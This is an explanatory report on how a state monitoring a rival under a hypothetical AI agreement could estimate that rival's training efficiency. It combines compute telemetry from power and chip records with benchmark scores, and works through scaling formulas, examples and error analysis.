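# Estimating a rival state's AI training efficiency from its compute use and its models' benchmark scores

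## What a monitoring state would know, and what it would try to infer

Training efficiency is how much ability a developer gets out of a given amount of computation. Outsiders can seldom observe it directly, but they can estimate it roughly from how much computation the developer used to train a model and how well the model performs. If two models perform equally well but one took a tenth of the computation to train, its developer is about ten times more efficient by this measure.

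A state could make this comparison about a rival if the two had an agreement that let each measure activity in the other's data centers. The state that receives the measurements is the monitoring state, and the state being measured is the host state. The measurements, such as power draw, chip counts and running time, are called compute telemetry, where "compute" means both computation and the chips that perform it. They would be meant to show whether the host keeps its promises, but once the host releases the model it trained, the monitoring state could also use them to judge how well the host's engineers use their chips.

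### Training runs, FLOP and benchmarks

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training run sets them. Chips feed text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, over and over. The work is simple arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at a third of full speed for 100 days, complete about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is the right order of magnitude for a leading model of recent years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

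Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, is a long pass through a very large body of text that gives the model its general abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a model. The American developer Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks in November 2026 to allow time to strengthen its safeguards. In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This is how developers produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

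The model is run for users only after both stages. Engineers call this inference, in a sense unrelated to drawing conclusions. It often uses the same kind of chips as training, sometimes in the same buildings. If a site performs 2 × 10²⁵ operations in half a year and half of them serve customers, a monitoring state that counted them all as training would estimate twice the model's actual training compute, which would halve the host's apparent efficiency.

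More training compute usually gives a better model, because developers can use it to train a model with more parameters, which can capture finer patterns, and to train it on more text. Researchers have found the relation regular enough to plot as a curve of ability against training compute. Models can also improve in other ways. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

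The same essay sets out the standard way to express such gains. A developer that finds a better algorithm or better data reaches the same ability with less compute, which shifts the whole curve. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Multiplying this gain by the compute actually used gives the effective compute, which is the amount a fixed older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. For example, a developer that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the older one has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer's efficiency in this sense is usually called "algorithmic efficiency", though it covers better data as well as better algorithms.

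All of this requires a way to tell whether two models are equally good. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One long-standing benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on it than the company's much older GPT-3, although the two took about the same training compute. An Epoch AI essay calculates from cases like this that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. But a benchmark measures only performance on its own tasks. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at real work, which makes them look more efficient than they are.

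### Why an agreement would measure compute

Proposals for international AI agreements center on training compute because it is one of the few parts of AI development with a physical footprint. Code fits on a small drive, but a leading training run takes thousands of specialised chips and months of electricity. Wasil and colleagues describe an agreement that might forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or require a licence for them, and might also cap the size of data centers. They concede that no single metric is perfect but defend a FLOP threshold as a relatively straightforward place to draw a line. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that a state that restrains itself while its rival cheats may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so each side may refuse to sign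 unless it can check the other's compliance.

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues lay out, the host state declares what it did with its large computing sites, and the monitoring state checks that the declared work happened as described and that the host did no undeclared work. Some AI chips could log their own activity, and network taps could intercept the data that passes between chips. Inspectors could use power meters and similar sensors to estimate the total computation at a site, then compare it with the sum of the declared jobs. A small trusted cluster would re-run parts of those jobs to see whether the results matched. Staff interviews, whistleblower protection and intelligence work would supplement these measurements. Wasil and colleagues add satellite images and customs records. They think a site's energy use could give a reasonable approximation of its FLOP, though perhaps one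 coarse enough to expose only large violations. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these tools, and that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based ones today.

### Where the talks stand

No agreement that limits or measures training compute is in force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed mainly to talk. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did agree on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, and on a regular exchange that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November,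 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither government has described anything in these arrangements that would let the other see into its data centers.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that rely on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of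 globalist regulation" of AI. In early December, a fourth meeting of the year was days away, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Few observers expect that meeting or its successors to produce limits on training. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the calls to slow AI development that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had published on 30 November, but were open to working with the United States on safety.

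A treaty that supplied compute telemetry is hypothetical, but states already have an interest in a rival's efficiency. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. In the same article, Bessent judged China's own chip industry to be "probably many years behind". The effect of such limits depends partly on how much capability Chinese developers can get from each chip they have.

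### What the monitoring state would try to learn

A monitoring state with good sensors would know how much compute went into training a model, a figure that outside researchers often lack. To estimate efficiency trends from public information, those researchers need three things for each model, according to an Epoch AI essay: its training compute, a measure of its ability and its release date. The state's compute figure might also include post-training, for which the public record is too thin to establish any trend. The state could also test the finished model itself if the host put it on the market.

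From this information, the state might try to infer how large the host's efficiency advantage is, how fast the host is improving, and what methods produced its results. The size of the advantage is the easiest to infer, and the methods are the hardest.

The monitoring state can estimate the size of the host's efficiency advantage from a single model. It works out how much compute a reference developer, most naturally one of its own companies, would need to match the model's benchmark results, and divides that by the compute the host used. The result is the efficiency ratio. A ratio of ten means the reference developer would need ten times as much compute, and a ratio below one means the host is the less efficient of the two. The monitoring state is also better placed than outside researchers here, since it can ask its own companies how much compute they used.

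A monitoring state has to choose carefully which model it compares the host's against, because training methods are improving everywhere. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If the best guess is right, a host that matches a year-old American model with a tenth of its compute has only kept pace. Matching an American model of the same month with a tenth of its compute would be a large lead. The host's advantage may also change with scale, because some methods save more in larger training runs. A state that measured the advantage on a modest model could therefore misjudge what the host would do with a much bigger data center.

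The rate of improvement is harder to estimate, since it takes at least two models from different dates and the errors in both estimates carry over. If the host's ratio against a fixed reference was estimated at 2 last year and 6 now, it appears to have tripled. But if each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true change lies anywhere between a decline of a quarter and a twelvefold gain. Repeated errors matter less, since a power meter that reads a fifth too high in both years does not affect the estimated growth rate. A longer series of models narrows the range, provided that the benchmarks can still distinguish the models. Benchmarks tend to saturate as the best models come to answer nearly every question correctly.

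Public estimates of the field-wide rate vary widely. Those that the Epoch AI essay collects for pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. This is partly because researchers have had to pool models from many companies and assume that all of them were equally efficient at any given moment. That assumption is plainly false, and one critic estimates that the resulting growth rates could be up to nine times too high. A monitoring state that followed one host developer from model to model could drop the assumption if its telemetry could distinguish that developer's runs from those of its neighbours.

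The methods are harder to infer, because very different causes can produce the same ratio. A host may have found a better architecture, cleaned its data more carefully, or trained on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. The Epoch AI essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, a compact copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency depended on someone else having trained the larger model first. A monitoring state would want to know which kind of gain it was looking at, because it might copy a better architecture, while a gain from distillation could shrink if the host lost access to stronger models.

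Even when researchers can examine the models, they struggle to work out how much each improvement contributed to efficiency gains. The essay compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. The essay tentatively attributes much of the gap to better data and to methods that help more at larger scale, but leaves open whether the numbers add up. Both models can be downloaded, whereas a monitoring state might have only a power record and a set of test scores. An agreement designed to keep each side's models, data and code confidential would withhold the material that could settle the question.

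## How the efficiency estimate is calculated

A monitoring state can calculate the efficiency ratio with simple arithmetic from a compute figure, a set of test scores and a reference curve. The curve relates training compute to ability for models that one developer trains by one fixed method, so it shows how much compute that developer would need to match the host's model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a simple curve of this kind to public models, which a state could use as a starting point.

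### The equation

The curve is a straight line once compute is on a logarithmic scale:

C = k ln F + b

C is the capability score, a single-number summary of a model's results on many benchmarks. F is the model's training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k sets how much the score rises as compute grows. The last term, b, is the quality of the training recipe, meaning the architecture, data, training settings and post-training steps. If two developers use the same compute, the one with the higher b gets the better model.

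The score rises with the logarithm of compute, so every doubling of compute adds the same amount. At k = 0.168, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a doubling adds about 0.12 and a tenfold increase about 0.39. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60, its successor GPT-4o scores 1.77, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting scores 2.65. Raising the score by a full point takes about 380 times as much compute, so small errors in scores cause large errors in the efficiency estimate.

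Only the difference between two developers' values of b is meaningful. GPT-4's value is about −8.2 because the line is extended back to a training run of a single operation, where no real model exists.

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. Ho and colleagues used three families from the American company Meta, with four models in each, and measured how steeply the score rose with compute within each family. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and their average, 0.168, is the central estimate. Pooling every model with a known compute figure gave 0.22, which they consider too high because later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so a line through all of them attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute. They also doubt the low Llama 3.1 value, but found no strong reason to drop it. The central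 estimate is based on twelve models from one company, and another developer's slope could well differ.

The efficiency ratio follows directly. Suppose the reference developer has trained a model with compute F_ref and score C_ref, and the host has trained one with compute F_host and score C_host. To match the host, the reference developer keeps its own recipe and changes only the compute, so it moves along its own curve. Its score has to change by C_host − C_ref, which takes a compute budget of

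F_match = F_ref × exp((C_host − C_ref) / k)

The efficiency ratio R is F_match divided by F_host. In logarithms:

ln R = (C_host − C_ref) / k − ln(F_host / F_ref)

The first term converts the gap in scores into a gap in compute. The second removes any part of that gap the host closed by using more compute. If both developers have the same k, the expression reduces to (b_host − b_ref) / k, so R is the difference in recipe quality, expressed in compute.

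The k in this formula measures how the reference developer's models improve with compute. To calculate R for a given model, the state does not need the same information about the host's models, which the host is unlikely to publish. If the reference developer is one of the state's own companies, the state could ask for the results of its internal scaling tests, in which developers train small models of several sizes before a large run, and use them instead of Meta's slopes.

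The score gap and k must also be in the same units. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index built on the same idea, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On that scale k would be about 4 or 5 points, judging by the two models' scores in Ho and colleagues' table. Rescaling multiplies the score gap and k by the same factor, so R doesn't change, but using index points with k = 0.168 would give a meaningless result. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a statistical method from educational testing, designed to compare students who sat different exams, so a careful user would fit k to it again.

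### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, the reference model is GPT-4, with C = 1.60 and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Eighteen months after GPT-4's release, a host releases a model that scores 1.77, the same as GPT-4o. Telemetry shows that the host trained it with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of GPT-4's compute.

Dividing the score gap of 0.17 by 0.168 gives 1.01, and exp(1.01) is about 2.75. With GPT-4's recipe, OpenAI would therefore have needed 2.75 times GPT-4's compute, or 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to reach a score of 1.77. That figure is the host's effective compute measured against GPT-4's recipe. The host reached the same score with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so R is 11.

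R is only moderately sensitive to k. It is 9.4 with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 and 16.5 with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. Most of the ratio comes from the fourfold difference in compute, which does not depend on k.

GPT-4's compute is the weaker input. OpenAI did not disclose it, so Epoch AI estimated it from secondhand reports. Epoch AI's database table *Compute-intensive models* gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would complete 6.4 × 10²⁵. Real runs fall well below this because chips wait for memory and for each other. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide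 to how it fills gaps in its data, puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 percent. At one-third utilization, the run would complete 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the table.

The same guide gives GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" grade, which allows for an error of about thirtyfold either way. That grade describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, number of parameters and dataset size), and the interval for the compute figure is much narrower. Even so, the example's R would be 4.5 if GPT-4's true compute were at the bottom of that interval and 24 if it were at the top.

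A state could avoid this problem by choosing a better-documented reference. For example, Meta published that Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training a model of this kind takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and agrees with the figure Meta reported.

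Some published compute figures can't be used in this calculation because they were themselves inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is an estimate based on how much compute comparable models had needed to score as well. On models with known compute, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The larger problem is that using the figure to estimate efficiency is circular, because Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so the figure already contains an assumption about efficiency. With GPT-4 as the reference, GPT-4o's figure gives an R of about 1.5, but that value reflects how Epoch AI fitted its curves and is not independent evidence about OpenAI's training methods. Epoch AI itself tells users to exclude such figures from any analysis that relates scores to compute.

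The two compute figures must also count the same things. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in a single fused step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations. If a monitoring state's telemetry counted it as one, the state would record half the host's compute and double its apparent efficiency. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model, in a separate column. In a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier GPT-4.5, Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final run, without the experiments before it. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. Sensors that measured a whole site would pick up the experiments too. If the state divided its own company's final-run figure by a site-wide total for the host, the host would look less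 efficient than it is.

### Subtracting the progress of the field

To compare the host with its contemporaries, the state has to divide out the whole field's progress in the 18 months after GPT-4. Ho and colleagues find that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models at each date, excluding those they knew to be distilled. Over 18 months that comes to about 0.45. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives 14, the efficiency ratio an ordinary leading developer should have relative to GPT-4 by then. The host's ratio of 11 is slightly lower, so its recipe is not ahead of its contemporaries' and is about as good as the field's was 16 months after GPT-4.

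That verdict is less certain than the ratio. Ho and colleagues get a different yearly rise in b for each value of k, because a lower k means that better recipes account for more of the observed progress. The table applies each pair of values to the same host. Its last column divides R by the value expected of a contemporary, so a figure above one means the host is ahead.

| Source of k | k | Rise in b per year | R against GPT-4 | Expected R after 18 months | Host relative to contemporaries |
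|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 9.4 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 11 | 14 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 16.5 | 150 | 0.1 |

The host is a third more efficient than its peers with the Llama 2 slope and nine times less efficient with the Llama 3.1 slope, even though every row uses the same telemetry and scores. R barely depends on k here because the host's score is close to GPT-4's. The expected progress depends on k much more because it is calculated by dividing a much wider gap by k.

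If the reference model came out in about the same month as the host's, there is no progress to subtract, but the choice of company still matters. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. By the formula, OpenAI was about five times as efficient as xAI at the time. A host as efficient as OpenAI would have a ratio of 1 against OpenAI and 5 against xAI, so a state would have to compare the host with several of the state's own companies to know whether it was ahead of their industry.

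### How errors carry through

The most favourable case for the estimate is when the two models have the same score. The first term of the formula and k then drop out, and R is the reference developer's compute divided by the host's. An error of a fifth in either compute figure produces an error of about a fifth in R.

Score errors distort the estimate more because the formula divides them by k before taking the exponential. If the state overestimates the host's score by 0.1, the error multiplies R by exp(0.1 / 0.168), or about 1.8. With the Llama 3.1 slope, the factor is 2.3. For comparison, the scores of the ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 of each other.

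To combine the errors, suppose that each of the two scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the host's compute is uncertain by a factor of two, so that the true value could as easily be half the estimate as double it. Assume the reference developer's compute is known exactly. Errors in ln R then add as squares:

variance of ln R = (0.05² + 0.05²) / 0.168² + (ln 2)² = 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66

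The square root is 0.81, and exp(0.81) is 2.25. The true ratio therefore lies within a factor of 2.25 of the estimate about two times in three. In the worked example, where R is 11, the range is about 5 to 25.

If the state had perfect telemetry, the compute term would disappear. Only the 0.18 from the scores would remain, and the uncertainty would shrink to a factor of about 1.5, or a range from 7 to 17. Sensors accurate to 20 percent would provide most of this improvement, bringing the factor down to about 1.6. The state would therefore gain very little by demanding more intrusive measurements to remove the remaining sensor error. Better tests would help more at that point.

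If the state had to use Epoch AI's public estimate for GPT-4 as its reference figure, the uncertainty in R would stay near a factor of 1.9 even with exact telemetry from the host, assuming the published interval describes the estimate's error fairly. This is one reason to take the reference figure from a domestic company that can share its internal records.

The error of 0.05 in the scores is an assumption. Ho and colleagues use it as an example when they generate artificial data to test their method, and nobody has measured it for a rival's model. If the errors were twice as large, the efficiency estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 2.3 even with exact telemetry.

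Errors that all go in one direction are worse, because averaging over more benchmarks will not remove them. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 higher on benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements than on benchmarks they do not report, though this gap could be due to chance. If the gap were real, and only the host had tuned its model to the tests, R would come out twice as high as it should.

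Uncertainty about k matters more when the two models' scores are further apart. By the formula, reaching GPT-5's score with GPT-4's recipe would take about 500 times GPT-4's compute if k is 0.168, 190 times if it is 0.20, and 6,300 times if it is 0.12. No one has trained a model like that, so these figures can't be checked. It is also doubtful that the line applies to GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI declines to infer the compute of reasoning models from their scores, since training compute and performance may relate differently for them. A state should choose a reference model of the same type, with nearly the same score, released at about the same time.

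### What a single ratio cannot separate

Even with perfect inputs, R gives only the gap between two values of b, and b covers everything that affects a model's score except the compute the state has counted. This includes better algorithms, better data, distillation, and post-training if the compute figure omits it.

These contributions add up inside b, so they multiply inside R. The host's factor of 11 in the worked example might come from an architecture 2.2 times as efficient and data that give another factor of 5, or from some other combination with the same product. The state cannot tell which, because it has only one equation, with a separate unknown for each source of efficiency. Better sensors would make the total more accurate but would not show how much each source contributed.

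Post-training could account for the whole ratio. One estimate that Epoch AI collects is that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient on difficult science and mathematics benchmarks. If the host had trained its model to reason and the reference developer had not, a ratio of 11 might be due to little more than the host adopting a technique its rivals already knew.

Undeclared compute is the most awkward possibility for a monitoring state because it can look like efficiency. In the example, a developer using GPT-4's recipe would have needed 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the host's score. A host using that same recipe could therefore have produced the model by declaring 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and hiding the other 5 × 10²⁵ in a facility without sensors. The state would see the same score and the same telemetry in both cases. Hiding less compute would still inflate the estimate. If the host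 ran post-training elsewhere, and that stage used as much compute as the declared run, the true ratio would be 5.5 rather than 11. A surprisingly high R could therefore reflect either skill or cheating, and the state would need other evidence, such as satellite images or chip records, to tell which.

Epoch AI points out that gains from distillation do not behave like ordinary effective compute. A better architecture lets a developer reach new levels of ability with the compute it has, whereas distillation mostly lets it match the ability of an existing larger model. If the state multiplied the host's next compute budget by 11 to forecast its next model, it could badly overestimate that model's ability.

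Ho and colleagues tried to keep distillation out of their estimates by excluding models they knew were distilled. They acknowledge that developers often do not disclose distillation, that even leading models may be partly distilled, and that many recent models probably trained on some synthetic data (text generated by other models). A monitoring state would face the same difficulty, and the host would have more reason than these developers not to disclose how it trained its models.

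If the host trained several sizes of model with one recipe, as Meta did with four, and the telemetry covered every run, the state could estimate the host's own k as well as its b. It would learn how the host's efficiency changes with scale, but still not what produced that efficiency.

### From a single ratio to a rate of improvement

If the state follows one host over time, it can estimate how fast the host is improving. Subtracting the formula for an earlier model (1) from the formula for a later one (2) removes the reference developer's score and compute:

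ln(R₂ / R₁) = (C₂ − C₁) / k − ln(F₂ / F₁)

Dividing by the years between the two models gives an annual rate. Suppose the host's next model comes out a year later, scores 2.10 and takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The score has risen by 0.33, which is equivalent to a 7.1-fold increase in compute at k = 0.168. The host used only 1.6 times as much compute, so its efficiency grew about 4.5-fold in a year. With the same k and the figure of 0.297 a year, the field's efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so this host is falling behind. With the other slopes, the host's rate could be anywhere from 3.3-fold to nearly tenfold.

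The uncertainty in GPT-4's compute no longer affects the result, but random errors in the scores still do. With the same error of 0.05 in each score, the annual rate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 if the models are one year apart and 1.2 if they are two years apart. Five models spread evenly over the same two years would barely reduce the uncertainty, so the length of the record matters more than the number of models.

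Very short intervals can produce absurd results. Ho and colleagues warn that a fivefold difference in compute over the month between Grok 4 and GPT-5 would be a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, if it continued for a year. A gap between two companies at one moment doesn't show the pace of progress, so it shouldn't be treated as a trend.

The state has to compare models using scores from the same scale and tests run under the same conditions. Epoch AI may revise the points that anchor its index as it adds new models and benchmarks, so the state should rescore the old models whenever the scale changes. Otherwise, it could mistake a change in the scale for progress. The test conditions have to match because a model often scores higher with a better prompt, more time to reason or software that lets it use tools.

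The compute figure also has to cover the same stages of training each year. If the telemetry covered only pretraining in one year and included reinforcement learning in the next, F would rise without any change in the host's methods, and the host would seem to have become less efficient. If a developer moved work from pretraining into post-training and the sensors missed the post-training, the host would probably seem to have become more efficient.

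A change in the type of model can make estimates in the series incomparable even if the sensors detect everything. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-5, released less than six months later, scores 2.65. At equal compute, the gap would imply a 28-fold gain in efficiency, and since GPT-5 used less, the formula gives an even larger gain. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so the jump reflects this change as well as ordinary improvement. A state relying on the formula alone would have seen a sudden burst of progress at OpenAI and might have projected it forward. The same problem arises if a host alternates between large flagship models and small distilled ones. The small models would look far more efficient, and the trend would depend on which kind came out last.

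Scale is the hardest factor to hold constant, because developers keep building bigger models. The equation assumes that a better recipe raises scores by the same amount whatever the size of the run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists this among its main weaknesses, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the gains did change with scale. Suppose the host's true slope is 0.20 and the reference developer's is 0.168. If the host then uses its existing recipe in a run twelve times as large, its score rises from 1.77 to 2.27, and its efficiency ratio goes from 11 to about 18. The time series then shows a 60 percent gain in efficiency, even though the recipe hasn't changed.

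## How well sensors measure the compute of a training run

The efficiency formula requires the host's training compute in FLOP, but a sensor in a data center records power, current or running time. The monitoring state would have to calculate FLOP from either the number and type of chips and their running time or the energy the chips used.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, write the conversion as a product:

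training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilization

A chip's peak speed is the highest number of operations per second its manufacturer lists. Utilization is the average share of that speed the chips reach during the run.

Suppose a host trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. The run uses 14.4 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). At full speed, the chips would complete 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 25 to 50 percent utilization, they would complete between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimating state knows the total to within a factor of two.

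The range is much wider if other facts are missing. The table takes plausible values for each, mostly from Erben and colleagues.

| Unknown fact | Plausible values | Spread in the estimate | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Nvidia A100 or H100 | 3-fold | Purchase records or inspection |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2-fold | The host's declaration, checked by re-running part of the job |
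| Running time | Two to four months | 2-fold | A power record |
| Utilization | 20 to 60 percent | 3-fold | The job's own logs, or a partial re-run |

A state that knew only the number of chips would face a 36-fold range in its estimate of a run's compute. It could not safely narrow that range with typical values from past runs. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so a training time from two years ago would be about half the current one.

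The number format is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones. If a chip runs jobs in both formats at once, its logs do not separate them. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter format, even though this may overstate the total. That is sensible for a regulator looking for very large runs, but it would bias an efficiency estimate against the host.

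Utilization is the hardest of the four to measure. Monitoring software for Nvidia chips reports a percentage called utilization, but it measures the share of time the chip is active, and a chip that is active 90 percent of the time can still reach only 40 percent of its peak speed. To calculate utilization as the formula defines it, the state would multiply the tokens processed per second by the FLOP per token, then divide by the peak speed. The FLOP per token depends on the model's size, which the host may want to keep secret. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable utilization for a given job and cluster, and the corresponding power draw, among the open research questions for verification.

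Published chip-hours, such as those DeepSeek gave for DeepSeek-V3, also leave utilization unknown unless the developer discloses enough to count the operations directly, as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B. Erben and colleagues report that the simple rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for that model, about 6 percent lower than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. Meta's 16,384 H100s would need 27 days to do that much work at full speed, and between 45 and 134 days at 20 to 60 percent utilization. Anyone who knew the running time could therefore work out the utilization.

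### From energy to FLOP

Every operation costs energy, so a power meter offers another way to estimate the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, use a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power in watts, or joules per second. F here is the number of operations per second, not the training compute that F stood for in the efficiency formula. The factor r is the energy that one operation costs, in joules. P₀ is the power that does not depend on the amount of computation, such as the draw of an idle chip and its cooling. Adding this up over a run of length T gives the total energy E, and rearranging gives the number of operations:

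operations = (E − P₀T) / r

But r, the energy used per operation, is not fixed for a given chip. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on an A100 by having the chip multiply large matrices, which is most of the work in training. In 16-bit format, one operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the values of the numbers. The format had a much larger effect, with 32-bit, the most energy-intensive format, using about 13 times as much energy per operation as 8-bit integers when nothing else changed. The researchers could not vary the chip's voltage, which they expect to change the energy per operation by a further factor of about 1.5.

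The idle power, P₀, is smaller but not negligible. The idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on its recent activity, compared with roughly 370 watts at full load. A state that ignored P₀ would count idle time as computation. A meter on the building's supply would also pick up power conversion losses and cooling, which the chip's internal meter leaves out.

As a larger example, suppose that 10,000 A100s draw an average of 300 watts each for 60 days, using 1.6 × 10¹³ joules in total. The 16-bit figures above for energy per operation already include the chip's idle power, because Kimpson and colleagues divided all of its energy by its operations, so there is no P₀ to subtract. Dividing the total by those figures gives between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The upper estimate is implausible because it would require 87 percent of peak speed, and the A100 in the experiment reached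 only 79 percent when it did nothing but multiply matrices. A real training job also uses energy to move data between chips, so its total would probably be nearer the lower estimate or below it. The state can thus use the chip formula to rule out part of the range that the energy formula allows.

Calibration helps more. If the state can run known jobs on the same type of chip in the same format, it can measure how much energy the chip uses per operation instead of assuming it. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and got results within 2 to 3 percent of each other, though they did not test other models of chip. But they find that power alone bounds the total computation only loosely without the operator's cooperation.

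A forum post, *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, reports a test of calibration on cooperative jobs. The experimenter trained small language models on two linked Nvidia V100s, an older chip, in 88 configurations that differed in width, depth, text length and batch size. Software counted the FLOP each job required. The experimenter fitted the relationship between energy use and FLOP on two-thirds of the configurations, used it to estimate the FLOP of the remaining third, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

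Compute estimates based on power alone had a median error of 12.9 percent. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the chips raised the error to 15.1 percent, while a small neural network trained on all the signals reduced it to 10.4 percent. An error of this size matters less to the efficiency ratio than a small error in the benchmark scores. But the estimates for some configurations were off by more than 20 percent, and every job used 16-bit numbers and random text on two chips. A leading training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange data, and nobody has published the same test at that scale.

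### Which operations belong to the model

Both conversions have another problem that better sensors would not fix. A power meter responds to every operation the hardware performs, but researchers usually count only the operations a model's training method requires. The two counts can differ even in a single successful run. Training is usually estimated to take six FLOP per parameter per token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the first step and recompute them when the second step needs them. Recomputing all of them would raise the total to eight FLOP, a third more, and produce the same model.

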